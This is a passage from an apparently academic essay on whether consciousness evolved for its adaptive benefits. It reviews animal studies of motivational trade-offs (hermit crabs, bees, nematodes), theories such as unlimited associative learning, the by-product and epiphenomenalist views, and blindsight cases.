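The biologist Robert Elwood has tested real hermit crabs in a situation much like the invented one. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) describes a study in which some crabs lived in periwinkle shells, which they prefer, and others in top snail shells. Every two seconds the experimenters gave a stronger shock inside the shell. Crabs in the preferred shells left at 17.7 volts on average, and those in the poorer shells at 14.99. The first visible reaction, a shrug or a withdrawal, came at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell. So the quality of the shell affected the decision to leave but not the initial reflex.

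Elwood and Appel then gave every shocked crab ten shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and more of them left the poorer kind. Some then attacked the empty shell as they would in a fight over it. Most shocked crabs stayed, but when offered a new shell of the same species 20 seconds later, they approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in. A further study found similar changes a day after the shocks. The shocks seem to have made the crabs value their old shells less, an effect that lasted too long to be a reflex.

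Another experiment added the smell of a predator. The voltage rose by one volt every ten seconds until the crab left its shell or the shock reached 25 volts. In plain water 95% of the crabs left, and with the smell of a harmless animal 80% did, but with the smell of a predator only 41% left. Elwood takes this as a trade-off between escaping the shock and avoiding the predator. The result doesn't fit the simple sum perfectly, though. If the smell lowered the value of being outside, the crabs that did leave should have stayed until the shocks were stronger, but they left at about the same voltage as the others. The smell may have kept some crabs inside regardless of the voltage, rather than being weighed against the shock.

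Researchers have rarely measured whether such changes help an animal survive, but one study of amphipods, small shrimp-like crustaceans, did. After electric shocks, the amphipods spent more time in a dark refuge and survived better than unshocked ones when predatory fish were in the water. Drugs that reduce anxiety in humans weakened the effects of the shocks. This directly supports the claim that a lasting bad state can help an animal survive, although the state might have the same benefit without being felt.

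Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 foraging bees, one at a time. Each bee could drink from four feeders on coloured squares. One pair of feeders always held 40% sugar, and the other pair held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. After the bees had fed with all the feeders at room temperature, the experimenters heated the first pair to 55 °C. When all four feeders were equally sweet, the share of feeding at the heated pair fell from a half to three tenths. When the cool feeders were much less sweet, the bees mostly kept drinking from the hot ones.

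The bees traded off heat against sweetness. In both phases they used the 40% feeders less as the alternative got sweeter, and heat made this decline steeper. The statistical support is modest (p = 0.039, from 32 bees), and every bee met the cool feeders before the hot ones, so the phases differed in order as well as heat. The evidence that the bees used memory is stronger. A bee cannot tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it, yet landings without feeding fell from 2.45 in a bee's first trip to 1.09 in her last, so the bees had learned which colours or places to visit. In a follow-up with only ten bees and empty feeders, they still landed in the same pattern. Gibbons and colleagues call these results consistent with a capacity for pain, but not proof of it.

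The nematode *C. elegans*, a much simpler animal, also makes trade-offs. Researchers put a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose between the worms and the smell of food. More worms cross when the smell is stronger and the barrier weaker. Biologists have mapped the worm's whole nervous system, so they know how it does this. In some cases three neurons are enough. One detects the smell, one detects the barrier, and both connect to a third, which adds their signals. If the smell contributes 8 and the barrier −5, the total is positive and the worm goes forward, as in the invented crab's sum. Hungry worms take more risks because hunger suppresses a feedback loop that would otherwise strengthen the danger signal.

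Brown and Birch conclude that how strongly a trade-off suggests feeling depends on the mechanism behind it, and they do not rule out that the worm feels something. The worm reacts to chemicals that touch it, and there is no sign that it represents the food or the barrier as things in the world. It can do little more than go forward, slow, reverse and turn. A hermit crab uses sight, touch and memory to judge a shell's colour, weight, size and fit, and takes into account whether the local predators crush shells or peel them. A bee weighs sugar against heat using a colour that means nothing in itself. Brown and Birch think the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features that make feeling more likely and the worm's have none, but they consider even the better cases far from conclusive.

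Most of the features they list, such as combining several senses and drawing on memory, would also be expected of access consciousness. The feature more specific to feeling is that intense pain overrides slower ways of deciding, and does so more as it gets worse.

That feature counts against Cabanac's version of the theory. Brown suspects that pain captures attention and makes weighing options harder, rather than serving as a currency for comparing them. People in pain do worse at telling high tones from low ones and at remembering which letter they saw two letters ago. They also take more risks and give too much weight to stopping their current pain. A patient deciding on surgery would probably choose better guided by a scan than by abdominal pain. Brown and Birch reply that there may be an older way of deciding, in which feelings drive behavior without careful comparison, and that this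 may be the only way available to an animal that can't deliberate. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the proposed benefit from weighing options well to responding quickly as a whole animal.

Brown and Birch also suggest a test. If pain works by seizing attention, a bee standing on a hot feeder should need more sugar to put up with the heat than a bee choosing from memory. If pain works as a neutral currency, both bees should need the same amount. The result would help to identify the mechanism, but they warn against expecting one pattern everywhere, because people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

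### Learning with no fixed limit

To choose well, an animal must know what things are worth, and it has to learn this for most things. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have built a theory of consciousness around this kind of learning. They start with two ordinary forms. In Pavlovian conditioning, a dog that repeatedly hears a buzzer just before it smells food learns to salivate at the buzzer alone. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, a hungry rat learns to press a lever because food follows. Ginsburg and Jablonka don't think either form, on its own, shows that an animal is conscious.

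Their marker is unlimited associative learning, and Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list what it adds:

- The animal can learn about a compound, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a certain smell. For a fish, a pattern of vibrations together with a pattern of colours may mean a predator, while either alone may mean nothing much.
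- The compound can be new, with no value from instinct or earlier learning.
- The animal can build chains. Once the buzzer predicts food, a light that predicts the buzzer acquires value too.
- It can learn across a gap, when the signal has gone before the reward or punishment arrives.
- It can quickly change the value it has learned, for example when a predator moves in beside a good feeding place.

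"Unlimited" means only that an animal could never exhaust the possible combinations in its lifetime. Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti's work on the origin of life. Gánti listed capacities that most biologists would accept as together enough for life, then looked for one observable property that required them all, and chose open-ended heredity. Ginsburg and Jablonka did the same with capacities that most researchers would accept as together enough for consciousness, such as perceiving objects as wholes, attending selectively, holding information over time, evaluating it and making it available across the brain.

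Ginsburg and Jablonka's *How Did Consciousness Evolve?* then matches the capacities on the list to what this kind of learning requires. To learn about an apple as red and round, an animal must combine the two features. If there is a gap between a signal and what follows it, the animal must keep the signal in memory. To learn what its own actions achieve, it must separate their effects from other events, which is the problem of reafference again. If the matching is right, an animal that learns in this way has every capacity on the list.

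The argument has two weak points. First, someone could accept that an animal has all these capacities and still ask whether it feels anything. Birch and colleagues answer that they mean the capacities are sufficient for feeling in living organisms under the actual laws of nature, so the bare possibility of an unfeeling duplicate is no objection. That is a fair way to set up a research programme, but it assumes the link between these capacities and feeling. Second, in 2020 Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested all the capacities together, even in rats, though researchers had found several of them separately in rats, rabbits, pigeons, goldfish, honey bees and fruit flies.

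The theory traces this kind of learning in vertebrates to the Cambrian, the period beginning about 540 million years ago in which most major groups of animals first appear as fossils. If nearly all vertebrates can learn in this way, they probably inherited the ability from an ancestor of that age. The same learning seems to have evolved separately in arthropods and in octopuses and their relatives. Ginsburg and Jablonka also argue that learning helped to cause the Cambrian's burst of new animal forms. An animal that can learn can exploit a new food or a new place without waiting for evolution, and predators that learn make life harder for prey that don't. The first claim could be true without this one, which is much harder to check because learning leaves no fossils and muscles, eyes and hunting all changed in the same period.

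Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, take the idea further by arguing that once animals choose mates and prey by patterns they perceive and feel something about, their choices shape the evolution of whatever they choose or avoid. They call this mental selection and argue that it produced elaborate signals that could not have evolved otherwise. But the selection comes from the animal's ability to tell patterns apart and to prefer some of them. A predator that learned to avoid a bright warning pattern without feeling anything would favour the evolution of the same pattern in its prey.

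The framework supports the argument from adaptive benefit less than it may seem to. Unlimited associative learning is a positive marker, and Birch and colleagues say that it can show which animals are conscious but does not aim to show which are not. A defender of step 5 needs evidence that consciousness is absent. The theory provides this only with the added assumption that consciousness evolved only when this kind of learning did, because the marker by itself gives only the latest date by which consciousness had evolved.

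### Life histories, groups and pleasures

The philosopher Walter Veit, in *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*, starts from decisions rather than learning. Organisms have to divide time and resources among growth, survival and reproduction, and biologists call the resulting pattern a life history. A young fish that feeds in open water grows faster and can breed sooner, but it is more likely to be eaten. Whether it should feed there depends on its size, its hunger, the danger and the time of year. If the fish distinguishes ten levels of each, it can be in 10,000 situations, far too many for evolution to supply a separate rule for each.

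Veit calls the difficulty of this problem pathological complexity. He argues that feeling evolved to deal with it in the Cambrian, when new ways of moving and acting gave animals far more to choose from, and that pleasure and pain reduce the whole problem to one scale. His account has an advantage over Cabanac's theory because it explains when a common currency would start to be worth having. A creature with two options and one danger, like the worm at its barrier, can manage with a few connections.

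In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) responds to the philosopher Christian de Weerd, who asks whether the way of evaluating options that appeared in the Cambrian might have been unconscious. De Weerd thinks that only psychological experiments on humans can distinguish conscious from unconscious evaluation. Veit replies that an evolutionary approach can use those experiments along with other evidence, just as biologists use human eyes to study how eyes evolved. This is right, but it doesn't yet help with valence. Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has investigated whether people can make motivational trade-offs without conscious feeling, and they think researchers lack reliable methods for separating felt from unfelt emotion. Until someone investigates this, facts about Cambrian life can support the view that evaluation became valuable then, but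 not that it was felt.

Andrews and Miller, in *The Social Origins of Consciousness*, propose instead that consciousness first benefited animals by helping them stay with their group. Animals lived in groups before the Cambrian. Some grew attached to the sea bed near their relatives, and others could drift together on currents. Then muscles replaced cilia (tiny beating hairs) as the main way of moving, which made animals faster, and growing nervous systems made their behaviour depend on memory as well as on their current situation. These changes made group-mates hard to predict. An animal that felt bad when alone or out of step with the group, and good when close to others, would pay attention to them and learn to keep up.

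Andrews and Miller draw on the similarity between the brain systems for social life and for emotion, and on preference tests in which animals of many species choose bodily pain over social pain. These tests are good evidence that company matters a great deal to animals alive today. They are weaker evidence about what came first, because hunger and injury matter to solitary animals too. Staying together may also not have required feeling. Computer simulations in which each individual follows a few rules about distance and direction reproduce much of the movement of fish schools and bird flocks. Andrews and Miller would say that such rules fail when individuals differ and change with experience. That may be so, but the animals would then need better prediction and a reason to attend to one another, and an unfelt signal that grew stronger with distance could supply the reason. Andrews and Miller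 say they do not address how the first feeling arose, and offer an account of why feelings would have been useful once animals had them.

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, start closer to Cabanac's view. No animal can measure its own fitness (roughly, its success in reproducing), but it can feel thirst, disgust or pleasure, which roughly track what helps or harms it. On their account, consciousness evolved to carry this information. They cite pain asymbolia, a condition in which brain damage leaves people able to locate an injury but indifferent to it. Such patients don't protect themselves properly, which suggests that people need to feel the unpleasantness of an injury, not just detect it, to protect themselves. But the brain damage affects how patients evaluate the injury as well as how it feels, so these cases don't show which of the two normally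 leads people to protect themselves.

The more original part of their account is that an animal that acts to get good feelings can begin to want them for their own sake, even when they no longer accompany any benefit. People eat too much sugar and jump off cliffs with parachutes because it feels good. Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could in principle signal what is good for an animal, but they argue that feelings still matter because the experience itself becomes the thing the animal pursues. Cabanac's rats could illustrate this, because saccharin is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Yet a rat that learned from an unfelt signal from its sweet receptors would also seek out saccharin. A proxy for fitness can stop tracking fitness whether or not the animal feels it, so the behaviour does not show that the proxy is an experience.

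### How much of this depends on travelling

Step 2 works only if the benefit comes from moving the whole body around, and these accounts differ a good deal in how far they support that.

The social account comes closest to requiring travel, because a group breaks up only if its members can go different ways, and a coral polyp can't lose its neighbours. But travel isn't quite essential even to this account, which covers being out of step with others as well as being far from them. Animals that never move may gain by releasing their eggs at the same moment. Andrews and Miller also think that consciousness, once it existed, took on other functions, so a species that became solitary would keep it. By the same reasoning, a species that stopped moving around might keep it. They also favour the view that all living animals are conscious. Taken literally, that includes corals and sponges, which step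 5 would rule out.

An animal does not need to travel to use a common currency. A tube worm cemented to a rock has to decide how long to stay hidden after a shadow passes, and the longer it hides, the less it eats. Like the crab, it is choosing between food and safety, though it moves only part of its body a few centimetres. Elwood expects pain to help an animal avoid a dangerous place afterwards and look after a wound while it heals, and only avoiding the place requires travel.

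Veit's life-history trade-offs are even more general, because every organism, including an oak, divides its resources among growth, survival and reproduction. To exclude oaks, Veit needs the further claim that movement makes the problem much harder for animals. This is plausible, because each step a foraging animal takes changes what it can reach next, so its choices multiply in a way that a tube worm's do not. But movement is then one source of difficulty among several, and a matter of degree.

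Unlimited associative learning requires an animal to act and to notice the effects of its actions, but handling things would meet this requirement as well as travelling would. An animal fixed to the sea bed, with good eyes and several arms, could in principle learn in this way about whatever drifted within reach. Travelling brings an animal more new things to learn about, which helps to explain why this learning might be more common in animals that travel. On Moncoucy and colleagues' account, travel hardly matters, because thirst and disgust could inform even an animal that only opened and closed its mouth. Most of these accounts therefore imply that feeling is more valuable to animals that travel, but few imply that it is worthless to those that don't.

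### Learning without a brain

The other gap is between performing a function and feeling anything. The nematode's three neurons make the same kind of trade-off as the crab, and if Brown and Birch are right about how simple the worm is, they probably do it without feeling. The spinal cord raises the same problem for learning. In experiments by the neuroscientist James Grau and colleagues, rats learned to keep a leg out of salt solution after surgeons had cut their spinal cords off from their brains. Grau's group gave other such rats the same shocks at the same moments, wherever their own legs happened to be. These rats did not learn to hold the leg up, so the learning depended on the connection between the leg's position and the shock. They still failed to learn when the experimenters later let the leg's position control the shock. An isolated cord can also learn in Pavlov's way, so that a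 weak stimulus that has accompanied a strong one comes to alter a reflex.

Unless a severed cord has feelings of its own, this finding rules out the simplest link between feeling and learning. It is a particular problem for Moncoucy and colleagues, who claim that even simple instrumental learning depends on consciousness. They rely on experiments by Skora and colleagues, in which people failed to learn which response was rewarded when they were not aware of the cue. A cord that learns about its own leg has no such cue, so the two results don't contradict each other, but Moncoucy and colleagues' general claim needs narrowing.

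Defenders reply that only open-ended learning by the whole animal counts. Peter Godfrey-Smith, as quoted in *Consciousness at sea*, sees "no reason to think that evaluations must always be felt", since even bacteria approach some things and withdraw from others. He thinks feeling comes with the ability to connect any of a wide range of actions with its results. Mallatt and colleagues similarly hold that Pavlovian learning doesn't require consciousness and that only an advanced form of instrumental learning is a sign of it.

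This reply is more than a convenient redrawing of the boundary. The cord adjusts one response that the shock already provokes. It cannot learn that a colour predicts the shock, give up a meal to avoid it, or revise what it has learned when the danger moves elsewhere. Merker also has a reason to focus on the whole animal, since all its needs have to share one body. Ginsburg and Jablonka's reason for choosing their marker doesn't depend on the rats. They chose it because it seems to require every capacity on their list.

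But this reply gives up the most familiar reason for thinking that feeling is useful, which is that pain evolved because animals must learn to avoid harm. Simple avoidance doesn't require feeling, so any benefit of feeling must lie in open-ended learning, and defenders have to explain why that kind of learning in particular should be felt. Combining features, remembering across a gap and revising a value can all be described as ways of making information available for use, without mentioning feeling.

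*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites studies in which people learned to fear pictures they had not consciously seen. So some Pavlovian learning seems to survive without awareness, while in Skora's experiments instrumental learning did not. Defenders of the argument predict this pattern. But a cue that people don't consciously see is also unavailable for reasoning and decisions, so these results can't show whether instrumental learning needs conscious experience of the cue or only the ability to use it that way.

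Birch and colleagues allow that engineers might build an artificial system with unlimited associative learning and few or none of the capacities on their list. They do not count it as a counterexample, because such a machine would exist only because conscious organisms had evolved the ability first. This kind of learning can therefore still serve as a marker of consciousness in living things, but the concession means that it does not in principle require feeling. The claim is then about how evolution happened to produce such learning in bodies like ours. Read that way, it is quite plausible, and it gives biologists a decent reason to suspect that a bee that learns like this also feels. It gives no comparable reason to think that an organism that learns less, or stays where it is, feels nothing.

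## Whether consciousness was selected or came along as a by-product

All the functions proposed so far depend on step 1, the claim that consciousness changes what an organism does. Critics of that step say that consciousness may change nothing, or nothing that matters to survival. They say it may exist only as a by-product of something else that animals needed, in which case it would have no function, just as the blind spot in the eye has none.

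### Huxley's whistle and James's reply

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley defended the most extreme version of this view, epiphenomenalism, in his 1874 *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. Huxley held that changes in the brain cause states of consciousness, and he saw no evidence that states of consciousness cause changes in the brain. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine but has no influence on its machinery. On his account, when a greyhound chases a hare, events in its brain produce both the running and the desire to catch the hare, but the desire contributes nothing to the running. Huxley thought the same was true of people.

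Part of Huxley's evidence came from frogs that could still walk, hop and swim after losing the parts of the brain that he thought necessary for consciousness. He also described F., a French soldier with a head wound, whom the doctor Mesnet tested during spells when F. seemed unaware of most of his surroundings. F. began a letter on the top sheet of a pile. When Mesnet pulled the sheet away, F. looked slightly surprised and carried on writing on the next one. Mesnet did this repeatedly, so the fifth sheet had only a signature on it. F. then turned to the top of that page and appeared to read the letter over, moving his lips. He also wrote corrections on it, at the places where the words on the missing sheets needed them.

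Huxley granted that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious, and relied on the frogs to settle the question. The psychologist William James explained in *Are We Automata?* (1879) that they could not, because the facts fit two opposing arguments equally well. Huxley started from a frog that acted sensibly, assumed that it felt nothing, and concluded that sensible action in people doesn't depend on feeling either. The writer George Henry Lewes started from people, whose sensible actions seem to depend on feeling, and concluded that the spinal cord must have some feeling too.

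James's own argument started from the match between how experiences feel and whether they help or harm us. Burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. If feelings steer behaviour, natural selection explains the match, as the philosopher Herbert Spencer had proposed. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. But if feelings do nothing, burns could have felt delightful and breathing agonising without any effect on survival, so the match looks like luck. James accepted exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought them too unusual for selection to have corrected. He wrote that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

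An epiphenomenalist can answer that a law of nature may make brain states that drive avoidance feel bad. Selection would then make burns trigger avoidance, and the law would make them unpleasant. This explains the match, but only by adding a law that happens to pair avoidance with unpleasantness rather than pleasure. If feelings help to cause behaviour, there is no such coincidence to explain. James's argument is therefore good but not conclusive evidence against Huxley's version of epiphenomenalism.

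James's argument also covers only part of experience. If ripe tomatoes had always looked to us the way grass does, and grass the way ripe tomatoes do, we could have picked tomatoes just as well. The look of red doesn't fit its cause the way the unpleasantness of a burn does, so the argument is evidence that pleasure and pain have effects, but not that experience in general has them.

### By-products that have effects

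Unlike Huxley's imaginary steam whistle, a real one affects the engine by using a little of its steam, though this doesn't help to pull the train. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) take a similar view of consciousness in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*. They suggest that it may have come with some useful trait, or may have spread by chance, and that in either case it has no biological function of its own, though it could still have physical effects. The colour of the human cortex, for example, affects how it reflects light, but nobody thinks that cortexes became pinkish grey because reflecting light that way helped our ancestors.

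The by-product view is therefore weaker than epiphenomenalism. Epiphenomenalists must accept that consciousness is a by-product or an accident, because selection can't favour something that has no effects. But someone can accept the by-product view and reject epiphenomenalism. James's argument is still a problem for the by-product view if the unpleasantness of pain has always had a useful effect, but it doesn't count against the view for experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

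Robinson and colleagues also argue that several popular theories of mind lead to their view. Suppose that experiences are something over and above the physical events in a brain. Every movement of the body presumably has a sufficient physical cause. Events do sometimes have more than one sufficient cause, as when several fatal bullets from a firing squad hit the same person, but it would be strange if all our behaviour were like this. If it is not, experiences would have no effect on behaviour, and selection could not have favoured them. The argument does not apply to the view that an experience is a physical event in the brain.

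The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund doubts that this last position helps. In *The Mind-Evolution Problem*, Gutfreund (2018) asks why an antelope running from a lion needs to feel terror, given that its neural circuits fully explain the running. One answer is that the terror is the activity of certain circuits, so it does whatever they do. Gutfreund objects that evolution depends only on the animal's actions and the neural processes behind them, whether or not we can also describe some of those processes as feelings.

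This objection isn't convincing. If water is H₂O, then whatever H₂O does, water does, even though a chemist could describe a reaction without using the word "water". In the same way, if terror is a kind of neural activity, then selection for that activity was selection for terror. This identity answers the objection to step 1, but it doesn't explain why the activity is felt when activity in a severed spinal cord presumably isn't, and it doesn't help us decide which organisms are conscious.

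### Strong and weak claims about function

Robinson and colleagues base their main doubt on how natural selection works. If two animals search for food in exactly the same way, but their brains work out where to go by different calculations that use the same amount of energy, selection can't favour either calculation. For the same reason, it can't favour a conscious animal over an unconscious one that does exactly the same things using the same amount of energy. For consciousness to be an adaptation, it must have made some difference to what animals did.

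The claim that certain mental processes require consciousness can be strong or weak. In the strong version, no being could have those processes without consciousness. In the weak version, the processes depend on consciousness in organisms that evolved on Earth, though something else might have played the same role. Robinson and colleagues compare the weak version to the fact that organisms on Earth need DNA to reproduce, even if other molecules could carry heredity elsewhere.

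They doubt the strong claim because people do so much unconsciously and machines perform many mental tasks without seeming conscious. Machines now do far more than they did in 2015, including writing software and proving new theorems, but this counts against the strong claim only if the machines are not conscious.

The weak claim is easier to defend. Moncoucy and colleagues hold roughly this view. They allow that unfelt processes could in principle have done what feelings do, but only if evolutionary history had been different. Robinson and colleagues reply that this makes consciousness one contingent trait among many, when we might have hoped it was indispensable. That may be disappointing, but it doesn't count against the claim, because DNA may be just as contingent and nobody doubts that it has a function.

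The weak claim is a bigger problem for people who want to find consciousness in distant relatives. Vertebrates, insects and octopuses evolved complex brains separately, so if other mechanisms can do what consciousness does, one group may have solved the problem with feeling and another without it. That makes it harder to infer what a bee feels from what it can do. The weak claim doesn't affect step 5, because an organism that doesn't face the problem needs neither solution.

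### White horns

Calling any puzzling trait a by-product would be too easy, so Robinson and colleagues propose tests. They begin with an imaginary species that evolved bright white horns. The horns are useful, but their colour isn't and may even attract predators.

Suppose that a group of hornless animals leaves 100 offspring, while an equal group with white horns leaves 108 and one with dark horns leaves 110. If horns can be dark, whiteness is an accidental by-product, and dark horns should replace white ones given a large population and enough time. But if the animals can only make horns from white material, whiteness is a necessary by-product. White-horned animals then compete only with hornless ones, so white horns spread despite the predators. If the white-horned group left only 95 offspring, selection would remove the horns and their colour together.

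The blind spot illustrated this exception to step 4. Anyone who says that plants would have lost a consciousness that put them at a disadvantage has to rule out the exception.

Robinson and colleagues give three criteria for a plausible by-product. The trait must not have been harmful enough overall for selection to have removed it. It must lack either an obvious benefit or a plausible account of how selection produced it, and ideally it lacks both. There should also be at least a hypothesis about which useful trait it comes with. They argue that consciousness meets all three, since nobody has shown that it is a serious liability, there is no agreement about what it is for or how it arose, and it may come with brains of a certain complexity.

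The criterion about harm is reasonable, but it doesn't favour the by-product view, because an adaptation would also pass it. The criterion about missing explanations is the weakest, since it depends on how much biologists know at the time. Robinson and colleagues give an example themselves. The wiring of the vertebrate eye runs across the front of the light-sensitive layer. This long looked like an unfortunate accident, so someone applying the criterion fifty years ago would have called the wiring a by-product. Biologists now think this arrangement lets certain light-sensitive cells, which control the pupils and the body's daily rhythm, sit where they can catch enough light. The blind spot is still a by-product, but the wiring that causes it seems to have a function.

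The criterion requiring a hypothesis is the most useful one, because it would make the view testable. But "complex brains" is still vague about how complex a brain has to be, and in what way.

### Which explanation should be the default

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Owen Flanagan reached a similar position before Robinson and colleagues. Flanagan had argued in the 1990s that dreams are by-products of sleep. In 2002 he and Polger criticised several adaptationist accounts of consciousness and wrote that "no credible adaptationist account of consciousness has been given". But they held that biologists should assume that selection favoured consciousness until someone shows otherwise, because it looks so much like an adaptation.

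In 2000, Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham argued that the complexity of consciousness is evidence that it is an adaptation. Biologists can infer that an organ as intricate as the eye, with many parts that work together, is an adaptation before they know exactly what it does. Nichols and Grantham argued that consciousness is complex in the same way. Sight, hearing and touch arrive through separate systems, and several subsystems have to cooperate to combine them into a single experience. If the argument works, we can conclude that consciousness is an adaptation without agreeing on its function.

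Robinson and colleagues accept that experience is unified and that the system behind it is complex, but they reply that the system might combine the senses unconsciously, with the unified experience as a by-product of the result. Nichols and Grantham had anticipated something like this, and answered that a critic would have to show that the unconscious system is structurally distinct from a system for consciousness. But on the by-product view there needn't be a separate system for consciousness. A bicycle's shadow is intricate and moves in a coordinated way, but its complexity comes from the bicycle, and nobody designed the shadow.

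The argument from complexity gives good support to the claim that selection built the machinery that combines information from the senses. It would support the claim that selection also built experience only if experience were part of that machinery.

The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich doubts that either the adaptive or the by-product explanation should be the default. Her paper *Consciousness at sea* argues that we don't yet know enough about what consciousness is to call it complex or costly. As the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued, a by-product explanation also requires more than an adaptive one, because it must explain both why the useful trait evolved and how development ties the by-product to it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* adopts the working hypothesis that consciousness has a function, because this leads to testable predictions. This is a sensible way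 to choose experiments, as long as researchers don't later count the assumption as a result.

### If selection favoured valence

Many of the accounts in the last section attribute the important functions to valence, with pleasure and pain ranking options, teaching animals what to avoid, or keeping them close to their group. Mikhalevich asks whether selection for valence, if it occurred, was therefore selection for consciousness.

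The answer depends partly on what valence is. Some philosophers think it is a felt quality, so no pleasure can be unfelt. Others think pleasures and pains are commands, roughly "more of this" or "less of this", and Mikhalevich follows the philosopher Peter Carruthers in treating these as necessarily felt too. On both views the link is constitutive, meaning that being conscious is part of what it is for a state to have valence. Carruthers himself thinks valence is a representation of how good or bad something is. Such a representation need not be felt, so on his view valence and consciousness are at most causally connected, and either can occur without the other.

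Mikhalevich argues that the constitutive view doesn't settle the matter, even though it implies that selection for valence would bring consciousness with it. Suppose every bird's feathers were blue because of some quirk of development. Selection for wings would have spread blueness too, but not because blueness was useful, since the birds would have flown just as well with feathers of another colour. Consciousness might likewise be a property of every valenced state on Earth and contribute nothing to what valence does.

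The example is persuasive if consciousness merely accompanies valence wherever it occurs, but less so if valence consists of feeling good or bad. A wing that isn't blue is still a wing, but on that view a pleasure without feeling would not be a pleasure. We therefore can't remove the feeling and see whether the pleasure still works, only ask whether some other, unfelt state could have done the same job. This is again the difference between the strong and weak claims, and the possibility of an unfelt substitute wouldn't show that feeling has no function. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* usefully distinguishes "an inseparable element of something else that is an adaptation" from a useless by-product.

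The causal view is compatible with several evolutionary histories. If valence causes consciousness but consciousness has no useful effects, consciousness is a by-product. If one brain mechanism produces both valence and consciousness, consciousness may be a by-product of that mechanism. If both contribute to the same task, such as making a difficult decision, selection may have favoured both. Consciousness could also have started as a by-product and later become useful for making decisions, which would make it an exaptation. Evidence that valence is useful fits all of these histories.

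The last part of the problem is how to divide an organism into traits. Biologists can pick out a trait by its visible structure, by the job for which selection favoured it, or by whatever division suits their research. A biologist who goes by visible structure might count the blue feathers as one trait, which makes the colour part of an adaptation, while one who goes by selected jobs would include only what helps the bird to fly. Consciousness can likewise count as part of an adaptation or as a by-product, depending on the method, even when the facts about valence and consciousness are the same.

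Whichever method we choose, the dispute is partly factual, because we still have to ask whether animals with valence would have done worse if they hadn't felt it. The argument from adaptive benefit works only if they would have, and evidence that valence helps an animal choose does not show this.

### Seeing without sensation

Human patients seem the best place to look for an answer, because they can say what they experience. Ideally, researchers would find someone who had lost only conscious experience and record what that person could no longer do. No known condition fits that description exactly, but blindsight comes closest.

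The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey describes the discovery of blindsight in *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025). In Cambridge, the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz had removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey named Helen, and a year later she seemed completely blind. But an older pathway from the eye to the midbrain, the one frogs use, was intact. Humphrey sat with Helen and rewarded any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she reached for pieces of apple, and within a week she was touching a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, but when she was upset or frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark.

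Helen couldn't say whether she had any visual sensations. Weiskrantz then tested a patient, DB, who had lost the sight of half of his visual field after surgery on the visual cortex on one side of his brain. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but when made to guess, he could say where an object was and what shape it had. Someone who guesses at random between two shapes 30 times will average 15 correct, and will get 21 or more only about 2% of the time. A person who regularly does much better than chance must be using information from the eyes, whatever they say they see.

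Supporters of the by-product view can point out that vision without sensation guided reaching, avoiding obstacles and judging shapes. But DB had to be persuaded to guess and was unlikely to act on his guesses in daily life, which others can cite as evidence that consciousness has a function.

Neither reading is secure, because losing the visual cortex removes a great deal of information as well as any sensation. DB's poor use of his blind side may come from a weaker signal. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight have visual experience, but so faint and degraded that they don't call it seeing. If so, blindsight is not vision without feeling.

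Humphrey infers the function of sensation from what DB lacked. DB felt that his correct guesses had nothing to do with him, and Humphrey concludes that sensations give an animal a sense of self. On this account, someone who lost every kind of sensation would also lose the self. Animals with a self care more about their own lives, and they can use their own feelings to work out what others feel. Humphrey calls the resulting way of life a society of selves.

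A more recent patient, TN, makes this harder to believe. Two strokes destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain, and he says he has no visual sensations anywhere. He can still walk through a room full of obstacles and recognise colours and facial expressions. Unlike DB, he knows what he is perceiving and comments on it without prompting. Humphrey suggests that DB's normal vision on one side drowned out what he perceived on the other. That is plausible, but it explains why DB disowned his guesses without appealing to missing sensations. Humphrey could reply that TN may know what is in front of him without feeling that the seeing is his own, and that TN still has touch, hearing and pain to support a self. In that case, the evidence that sensation creates the self has to come from something other than blindsight.

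Humphrey's account of how sensation evolved is openly speculative. Simple animals responded to light or salt by moving. Later ones kept a copy of the command for that movement, from which they could tell what was happening to them. Eventually the movement itself stopped, and the command went to the brain's map of the body instead. This created a feedback loop, and Humphrey thinks that stable patterns of activity in such loops give sensations their peculiar quality. Nerves conduct about 5% faster for each degree of warming, so they are nearly three times as fast at a body temperature of 37 °C as at 15 °C. Humphrey suggests that this faster conduction set the loops going in mammals and birds, and that no other animals feel anything.

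This is also an argument from adaptive benefit, but it relies on a different benefit. Humphrey thinks consciousness would not help an octopus survive, so if engineers gave octopuses genes for it, the genes would soon disappear. But genes that make no difference to survival are subject only to drift and mutation, and selection would remove them soon only if they reduced fitness. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with step 2, because octopuses move about and explore as much as many mammals do.

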